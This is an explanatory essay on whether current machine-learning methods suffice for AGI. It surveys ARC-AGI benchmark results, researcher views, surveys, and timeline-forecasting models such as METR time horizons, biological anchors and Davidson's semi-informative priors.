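The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language and almost no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles need several steps of reasoning and take people about 300 seconds each.

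ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with interactive games. These are some of the main results on the three versions:

| Version | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% | Search through combinations of hand-written operations |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | About 5% | Language model without extended reasoning |
| 1 | 2024 | Best contest entries | 53.5% to 55.5% | Limited computing, extra training on each puzzle's examples |
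| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | 75.7% or 87.5% | The higher score took 172 times the computation |
| 1 | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | About $0.52 per puzzle |
| 2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | Model with 4 billion parameters, limited computing |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Extended reasoning |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Official set-up, no tools |
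| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official set-up |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's own memory features |

More pretraining raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 very little. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% after four years of rapid scaling. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that no approach of any kind passed 20% until 2024.

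Two new techniques then raised the scores. One was test-time training, in which a program uses a puzzle's examples to make small changes to a network's weights just before attempting the puzzle. The other was reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest language models still did badly on the first version of the test when they answered without extended reasoning. This is strong evidence that scaling the methods of 2019 would not have been enough, at least on this test. The techniques that were missing are both forms of machine learning.

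Part of the later improvement may have come from practice. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, taking 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although nobody had mentioned ARC or given it the code. A model that has seen many similar puzzles needs less of the ability Chollet wanted to measure to solve new ones.

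### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, but no instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In 2017, a network that had mastered the game *Breakout* failed when researchers moved the paddle up slightly, so unfamiliar games are a demanding test of transfer. They also require a player to learn causes by intervening, as Pearl wanted machines to do, and to guess at hidden rules, as Larson wanted.

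The score on each level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a good human player needed and a is the number the machine took. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The score is capped for machines that need fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

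OpenAI published that analysis in July because its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

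The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private set, which the foundation made harder, so the comparison doesn't establish which model is better. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not.

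Astra's two scores in September have the same explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, for the same model on the same games. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its best score was 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, and its best score was 99.9%. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

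The two scores measure different things, so neither is the "true" one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The Provider Adapter score shows what customers can get from the model with the features OpenAI built for it.

The 99.9% score supports the current recipe, since the memory software contains no knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier harness that did contain such knowledge, which researchers at Duke University wrote after studying three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game they hadn't studied but left it at 0% on another. The 99.9% score doesn't show that a network can succeed without hand-built software, though a score of 62.7% in a much simpler harness suggests that most of the performance came from the network. Outsiders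 can't tell how much of Astra's improvement over earlier models came from scale, new training techniques or practice on similar games.

Astra's notes also bear on the claim that networks can't learn abstract rules. Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in an algebraic shorthand that it made up as it played, and planned its moves in the same notation. With the Provider Adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, and admits it was wrong.

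People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses. The games are also small, closed worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### What is still in dispute

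*Learning after deployment.* When a company releases a model, it normally fixes the weights, so the model doesn't learn from its work as a new employee would. Further training doesn't easily fix this, because networks tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones, a problem that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Developers work around this with notes, summaries and periodic retraining. Astra's results show that such memory can support learning over a game that takes a person about 20 minutes or less, but not that it can replace six months of experience in a job, where much of what people learn is hard to write down.

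*Learning from few examples.* Astra needs fewer actions than people to learn a new game, which is the best evidence so far that trained models can learn efficiently. Sceptics reply that Astra first went through an enormous amount of training, while a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. But the teenager already has years of experience seeing and moving, so neither the model nor the teenager starts from scratch.

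*Physical skill.* A chapter on machines with bodies in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) argues that a system can't learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video, because it never finds out what its own actions do. But the chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots that perform at human level. Rodney Brooks is more doubtful about current efforts. He argued in a 2025 essay that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from videos of people working, because video leaves out touch, which a human hand senses with about 17,000 receptors. Nobody has collected data on touch at anything like the scale of written text.

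*Reliability on long tasks.* Small risks of failure add up over a long task. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that AI agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each hour a task would take a person. The chance of success on a task of length t would then be 2^(−t/T), where T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If T is 16 hours, the agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Ord's model may be too pessimistic about agents that notice and correct their own mistakes, because an error needn't ruin the whole task.

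### What leading researchers expect

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the most prominent defender of scale. In a February 2026 interview, he said he still believed what he wrote in 2017, that computation, data, training time and an objective that scales matter far more than clever new techniques. He now applies this view to reinforcement learning as well.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that companies should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and could be all of it. But he guessed that AGI would also require one or two more big breakthroughs. The gaps he tends to name include continual learning and long-term planning.

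Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He said today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He later added that scaling would keep producing improvements, but something important would still be missing. He said he had ideas about what it was but wouldn't discuss them publicly. If his ideas are good, the missing method already counts as known in Müller and Bostrom's sense, but nobody outside his company can check them.

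Others think language models are the wrong foundation, though they disagree about the right one:

- **Yann LeCun**, who left Meta to found a company that develops world models, told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that language models aren't a viable path to human-level intelligence. He wants world models to work with an abstract description of their surroundings instead of predicting every pixel or word.
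- **Richard Sutton** said in September 2025 that language models learn what people would say, not what will happen, and have no real goals. Although companies often cite his "bitter lesson" in favour of scaling them, he would start from the experience-driven agents that he and David Silver proposed.
- **Gary Marcus** continues to argue for neurosymbolic systems. In 2025 he claimed that models which improve when they can run code have vindicated him, because code is symbolic. He disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI.
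- **François Chollet** co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with program synthesis. In April 2026 the ARC-AGI-3 paper, written by the foundation he co-founded, described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well outside our reach".
- **Steven Byrnes**, the author of the *Foom & Doom* essays, expects the answer to be brain-like AGI. He argues in the first essay, from 2025, that people invented language, science and technology without any examples to imitate, and he doesn't think language models could do the same.

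Four of these five expect the answer to be mostly or entirely machine learning, and the fifth, Marcus, wants learning to be part of it. They therefore disagree mostly about which kind of learning will work. LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Chollet can each describe an approach they are working on or recommend, so they rely on known methods, while Byrnes's forecast depends more heavily on an unknown one.

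Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever, Sutton and Byrnes all made their comments before Astra, and any of them may have changed his mind since. These eight people are also a poor guide to how opinion is divided in the field, because journalists interview them partly for their strong views, and most run or advise organisations with a stake in the answer.

### The AAAI survey

AAAI surveyed a broader sample for its 2025 report, and 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

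The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half came from North America. The companies that build the largest models do much of their work in private, so academics may have known less about what those models could do, but they also had a smaller financial stake in the answer.

The percentages also need careful reading because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI reports that just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on machines with bodies. People who pick a topic probably have stronger views on it than those who skip it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% of researchers think human-like reasoning needs methods that are at least half symbolic, but that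 figure may represent only about 160 people. The 76% may come from a similar subset.

Readers can also interpret "current AI approaches" differently. The Decoder's headline applies the finding to language models, while TechSpot describes doubt about adding more computing power and data to current models. A respondent who expected success after one small change to training could have answered "unlikely", as could someone who expected no success for a century. The question gave no date, and The Decoder notes that the field has no agreed definition of AGI. AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, so the answers are weak evidence of what the same people would think after the results of 2026.

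*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally to surveys that treat researchers as forecasters. It argues that asking for predictions hides the uncertainty and diversity normal in science, and cites sociological evidence that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it. It rates the AAAI survey more highly because that survey invited researchers to reflect on their own field. But the survey's question about scaling asked for a prediction, and a single percentage doesn't show respondents' reasons. The survey is decent evidence that many academics in early 2025 expected AGI to need new ideas, but much weaker evidence that it does need them.

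### A wager on the transformer

Two machine learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have bet on a more precise prediction. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most benchmarks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027, and otherwise Rush wins. With about five weeks to go, Frankle looks likely to win. The companies with the strongest models don't publish full designs, but no other kind of network is known to have replaced the transformer in them. Some open models replace most of a transformer's attention layers, which relate each token to the others, with layers that need less computation, so the two might have to argue about what counts as "Transformer-like".

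The bet concerns only the design of the network. If Frankle wins, the transformer, a central invention, will have lasted almost ten years without a replacement, which gives some support to the view that known methods will be enough. But during those years, progress on ARC-AGI-1 stalled until researchers invented reasoning training and test-time training, both of which work with transformers.

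## How timeline forecasts count methods that do not exist yet

Frankle and Rush can settle their bet by checking which models hold the best benchmark results, but there is no similar check for whether the methods of 2026 are enough to build machines that surpass people. Anyone who forecasts a date for such machines therefore has to allow somehow for methods that nobody has described yet.

Counting a method that does not exist yet can raise or lower a forecast, depending on whether the method is an alternative to today's methods or a part they need. Suppose one forecaster gives today's methods a 30% chance of producing machines that surpass humans by 2040, and gives a 20% chance that a completely different method will do so by then. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Another forecaster thinks today's methods lack an essential part. She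 gives a 20% chance that somebody will invent it by 2040 and a 30% chance that everything else will be ready. If these are also independent, her forecast is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%.

An unknown method raises the forecast probability if it is an extra route to success and lowers it if it is a required part that is still missing. It's often hard to tell which case a forecaster has assumed in a published forecast, because the forecaster has included invention in another number, such as a growth rate or a yearly chance of success.

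### What surveys ask about methods

Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents about methods before asking about dates. They wanted people to think about what high-level machine intelligence would involve, and to find out whether those who favoured a particular approach would give different dates. About 550 people received the questionnaire and 170 answered. They could pick as many of 17 options as they liked, including these:

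| Approach that might contribute the most | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Other methods "currently completely unknown" | 32.5% |
| Other methods known to at least one investigator | 23.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

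The current recipe combines neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, but in Müller and Bostrom's survey, fewer than 40% of respondents picked each of these as an important contributor to high-level machine intelligence. Nearly a third expected an important contribution from methods that were still unknown. The survey found no relevant correlation between the approaches people picked and the dates they gave. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

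People who were counting on an unknown method may have expected somebody to invent it fairly soon, or respondents may already have had a date in mind that thinking about methods didn't change. An inconsistency in the answers points to the second explanation. About 30 people ticked the option that no method would ever contribute, but only seven said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%. Unless the others skipped that question, they gave a date for a machine that they had said no method would help create.

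The lack of a correlation is still weak evidence. Only about 55 people picked unknown methods, and they could tick other options too, so the poll might have missed a moderate difference in their dates. The wording also makes it unclear whether they thought an unknown method was necessary or merely promising. Müller and Bostrom call the list an eclectic mix and say the particular options "are not of much significance".

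A later AAAI survey asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but not when. Another later survey, conducted in 2023 by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues, asked 2,778 AI researchers about dates. It also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if algorithms had improved half as much. Answers to that question estimate how much past ideas contributed, but not how many more are needed.

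The dates in the 2023 survey depended heavily on wording. The median year for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question described machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when it described machines that could fully automate every occupation. Because such similar descriptions produced medians 69 years apart, readers can't infer much from the dates about how much time respondents were allowing for an invention.

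### Extending METR's time horizon

Other forecasters extend a trend in what AI systems can do. The one they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

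METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time, including Anthropic's, are closer to four months.

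The curve is easy to extend. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so going from 16 hours to a year of work takes seven doublings. That would take nearly four years at the rate since 2019, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months.

Both calculations implicitly depend on new methods. The faster trend began around when companies started training models to reason at length. Extending it assumes that this technique will keep producing gains at the same rate or that something comparable will follow. Extending the slower trend assumes that researchers will keep finding useful ideas as often, on average, as they have since 2019.

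Forecasters can reasonably assume that people will invent the methods their forecasts depend on. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, and engineers sustained that pace with manufacturing techniques that did not exist when the trend began. Someone who insisted on knowing each technique in advance would have made worse forecasts than someone who extended the trend. But extending a trend works only while people keep finding new ideas, and past growth does not show when those ideas are about to run out.

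A missing ability can also stay hidden when a test's tasks don't require it. If models can't learn on the job over several months, tasks lasting a few hours may not reveal it. The curve might then flatten once the tasks become long enough to require that kind of learning.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is an attempt to quantify the invention of better methods. It is measured by how much these methods reduce, over time, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

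In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how quickly methods for image recognition had become more efficient. They took six network designs from between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 contest. The 2019 design needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, so methods became about 1.7 times as efficient each year. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that methods become roughly three times as efficient each year.

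In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) attributes part of the difference between estimates to how hard the task is. Matching a 2012 network had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Harder tasks leave more room for better methods, so estimates can differ tenfold depending on the task.

A smooth yearly rate can also hide uneven progress. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations. In small experiments they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They explained much more when they compared designs at different scales, mostly from a single change, the move from long short-term memory networks to transformers. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so no single multiplier describes it.

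Suppose an old design needs C operations to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs only C^0.9. The new design reduces the number of operations by a factor of C^0.1, which is 100 when C is 10²⁰ and about 316 when C is 10²⁵. Someone who measured the saving at the smaller scale would underestimate how much the new design saves later, at the larger scale.

If most of the gain came from one invention, extending the average rate for another decade means assuming another invention of about the same size. That might happen, but one example is a poor basis for estimating how often such inventions occur.

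The measure also fails when an old method can't reach the required level at all. Pretraining alone hardly raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, and nobody knows how much more computation it would have needed to match a model trained to reason, or whether any amount would have been enough. Sceptics care most about inventions that make a task possible, and for those the ratio of old to new computation may not exist.

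### Biological anchors

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has argued that it's probably easier to predict how much computation a dollar will buy in 20 years than which computing architecture will deliver it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, used that idea to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, which means roughly AI with as large an effect on the world as the industrial revolution. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, her colleague Holden Karnofsky summarizes the method in plain language. It starts from the observation that larger models and more complex tasks cost more to train.

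The calculation has six steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs, and suppose that a neural network of comparable size could do transformative work.
2. Estimate how many examples the network would need and how long each would last. Together with the first step, this gives the computation needed to train it by the methods of 2020.
3. Make rival estimates from other biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood or in all animal brains over evolutionary history. Give each estimate a weight.
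4. Reduce the requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
5. Forecast the largest training run anyone could afford each year, from the falling price of computation and rising spending.
6. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that somebody could by then afford.

Round numbers illustrate the second step. Suppose the network uses 10¹⁵ operations for each second of experience and needs 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10²⁸ operations. If the network has to act for a day before it receives feedback on its performance, each example lasts about 10⁵ seconds and training takes about 10³³ operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

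According to Alexander's earlier article *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100.

The forecast accounts for new methods mostly in its fourth step. Cotra distinguished steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which would turn an impossibly expensive training run into a feasible one. She took her rate of steady improvement mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study, but lowered it because she thought progress towards a transformative system would be slower than progress in image recognition, a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers can work on directly. She also gave about 10% of the weight to the possibility that none of her anchors was high enough, meaning that 2020's methods would need even more computation than evolution had used.

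Cotra's estimate of how fast methods would improve turned out to be the weakest number in her report. By Alexander's account, she assumed that methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch's later figure was 3.0. She had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods using it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her numbers implied.

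Alexander describes the model as crossing a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, so small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal. Crossing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later model of the same type, and the result was 2030.

Alexander counts this in the method's favour, since correcting one or two inputs makes the forecast look sensible six years later. But "sensible" here means close to what informed people now expect, and they may all be wrong. Researchers can measure how fast effective computation grows, but they can only guess how much of it a transformative system needs until somebody builds one.

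### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that better inputs couldn't fix this kind of forecast. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988.

Moravec estimated from the retina that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. From hardware trends, he predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and they did so in 2008. He also predicted that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time, but it didn't. His forecast of computing power was excellent, but he couldn't use it to predict when anyone would know how to use that power.

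Yudkowsky generalises from this case. The date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed neatly. He thinks ignorance about either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

He also argues that the direction of the error is predictable. Researchers look for more efficient methods and rarely forget the ones they find, so an estimate of the computation needed based on 2020 methods will probably be too high by 2050. He thinks nobody will train a brain-sized network with a faster version of the 2020 method, and that if AGI arrives in 2040, it will come "via some route that you don't know how to take".

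Cotra's model includes algorithmic progress, and Yudkowsky replies by applying the same assumption to the past. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, it rose about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should be able to reproduce any 2021 result with 2006 techniques and about 50 times the computation. He doubts that they could, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to find ways to train networks with many layers.

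That is a fair test of whether a single rate can represent invention, and Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support him. If a new design's advantage grows with scale, an old design falls further behind as training runs get larger. The test is a weaker objection to forecasts that use the rate only as a rough average over many kinds of progress.

Yudkowsky used mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of a network for each token, to illustrate how training might become cheaper, though he said he didn't particularly expect it to lead anywhere. It has since become common in large language models, which shows how hard it is to pick the next idea. It lowered costs without replacing deep learning, so it is closer to what Cotra assumed in her model than to a new paradigm.

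### Karnofsky's reply

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) accepted many of the criticisms, including that the framework puts too much weight on computing power, but defended it as a way to bound plausible dates. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he also disputed that the forecast assumes transformative AI will come from modern machine learning.

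The argument for treating the estimate as an upper limit is that nobody would have to pay more than the known method costs. If companies could build such a system by brute force in 2060, a cheaper method invented before then would only bring the date forward, and a forecaster wouldn't need to know what that method was. Yudkowsky's claim that the estimate is too high would then be a reason to treat it as a limit rather than discard it.

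But this works only if the expensive method would succeed. In the terms of the two forecasters above, the unknown method has to be an extra route. If it is a missing part, computation can't replace it, and the year somebody can afford a brain-sized training run doesn't limit when such machines will arrive. The disagreement is therefore still about whether machine learning is sufficient. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review of such forecasts, similarly finds that many of them depend on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger versions of current systems will be enough.

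A limit can also be correct but of little use. Knowing that something will probably happen before 2100 doesn't help much in choosing between 2030 and 2070. Lower limits are weaker still, because a better method might need less computation than a brain does. Yudkowsky is confident that such a method is possible, since a chip can perform a billion sequential steps in the time a neuron takes to perform a few hundred.

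By February 2026, Alexander thought that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had happened. He regards the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 as interesting but too small a change to count. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for separately arguing that dates should be earlier than Cotra's, because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would invent something better while they waited. He thinks deep learning did pay off quickly.

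That argument is logically sound, since adding a possible route to AGI can't lower the chance of reaching it. But nobody has built AGI yet, so it is too early to say which route will lead there. How much has changed since 2020 depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander treats reasoning training as a bend in a curve, while someone who judges by ARC-AGI-1 might call it a new paradigm.

### Davidson's rule for counting failed years

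All these forecasts require some view about how machines will come to surpass people. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to do without one. He asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and had received only yearly reports on the field's effort and whether it had succeeded.

He started with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then takes the fraction of successes. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

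Davidson thought this was much too high, because the imaginary observations imply a 50% chance of success in the very first year. Ambitious research projects hardly ever go that well. He therefore used one imaginary success and many more imaginary failures. If the chance in the first year was p, then after n failed years the chance in the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

Statisticians call this yearly chance, given that the event hasn't happened yet, a hazard rate. Here it falls with every failure. The chance of success within m years is one minus the product of the chances of failure in each of those years. Most of the terms in that product cancel, so the chance of success is m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

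By 2026 there had been about 70 failed years since 1956, which gives:

| Chance in first year | Chance in next year | Chance within ten years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12.3% | 71 |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1,069 |

Forecasters learn less from failure when success was unlikely to begin with. If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1/300, seventy years without it lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Davidson likewise concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI in the next decade or two. A forecaster who thinks AGI very unlikely in that period must have expected it to take hundreds or thousands of years from the start.

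The forecast therefore depends on p. Davidson preferred values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He based this partly on a list of 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to develop, for which he found a median completion time of 75 years. He also reasoned that inventions that change work as much as AGI would appear less than once a century, which suggests a yearly chance below 1%. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

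Counting research effort instead of years raises the estimated probability of AGI by a given date. If each percentage increase in total research time counts as a trial, a period when the field is growing fast contains many trials. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' time and 15% when he counted computation. His overall estimate, which also allowed for AGI being impossible, was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

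This model counts known and unknown methods together among the things that might succeed in a given year, so the forecaster never has to say how many ideas are missing. Davidson also tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The chance of success was much lower in the early decades but later came within a factor of two of the simple version's, because it is uncertain how many steps researchers have already completed, and only one might be left.

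One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation Epoch AI published in 2022, commented that it makes no sense to talk of a first trial for AGI, let alone give it a probability. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection. He argues that nobody has to believe in literal trials, because the rule is just a convenient way to spread belief over the total time the task might take.

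Davidson acknowledges a more serious weakness, which is that the rule leaves out all evidence about how close the field is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his short-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 it may make them too low, because the rule ignores progress such as language models reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The rule gives a starting point for someone who has yet to look at the evidence. In Epoch AI's review of timeline models, it led to a median date after 2100, compared with 2052 for biological anchors.

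### Counting the insights still needed

The Median Group, a small research organisation, centred its forecast on invention. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes a passage saying that AI progress relies on accumulating insights, defined as advances in understanding that improve what machines can do without using more resources. The passage treats computing power as a separate, limited resource that won't be enough by itself. Methods not yet invented therefore count as missing insights in this model, and the forecaster has to say how many are missing.

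The simplest calculation of this type needs only two numbers, the average rate at which insights arrive and the number still required. If insights arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of getting at least k of them in t years is

1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

At 0.2 insights a year, researchers would expect two in a decade. The chance of having everything within ten years is then 86% if they need one insight, 59% if they need two and 14% if they need four. Halving or doubling the rate changes the answers a great deal:

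| Insights per year | One needed | Two needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 59% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 91% | 57% |

Two people who agree that AGI needs new ideas can still give forecasts of 2% and 98%. If it needs one or two more breakthroughs, as Hassabis guesses, the chance would be between 59% and 86% at the middle rate, assuming everything else was ready.

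Forecasters can estimate the rate of major insights from past ones, but the estimate depends on which advances they count. Counting only the transformer and reasoning training since 2012 gives about 0.14 a year, while adding six smaller advances gives nearly 0.6. People also tend to recognise insights late. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

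No historical record can show how many methods are still needed, because nobody can list ideas that haven't been thought of yet. A forecaster can estimate the number from the abilities that machines lack, but several failures may have one cause, and solving one problem may reveal another. The calculation can still be useful when the number is uncertain. For example, a forecaster who thinks one, two and four are equally likely can average the results at the middle rate and get 53%. But that figure is only as good as the reasons for considering only those three numbers.

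Insights may also depend on one another. One discovery can make the next much easier, or researchers may find the easy ones first and then slow down. The rate could rise if AI systems start to contribute ideas of their own.

These forecasts can differ greatly from Davidson's. If one insight is missing and insights arrive at a rate of 0.2 per year, the chance of success within ten years is 86%, while his rule gives 5.6% even at the top of his preferred range. The gap comes mainly from the starting assumptions, not the formulas. An insight count assumes that researchers are nearly finished, and Davidson deliberately excludes any such claim from his rule. A forecaster who uses the higher number therefore needs good evidence that only one insight is missing.

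### The newest forecasts

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It forecasts a series of milestones, including an "automated coder" that can take over all programming and a superintelligence much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. Much of that change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated, rather than from a new view about missing methods.

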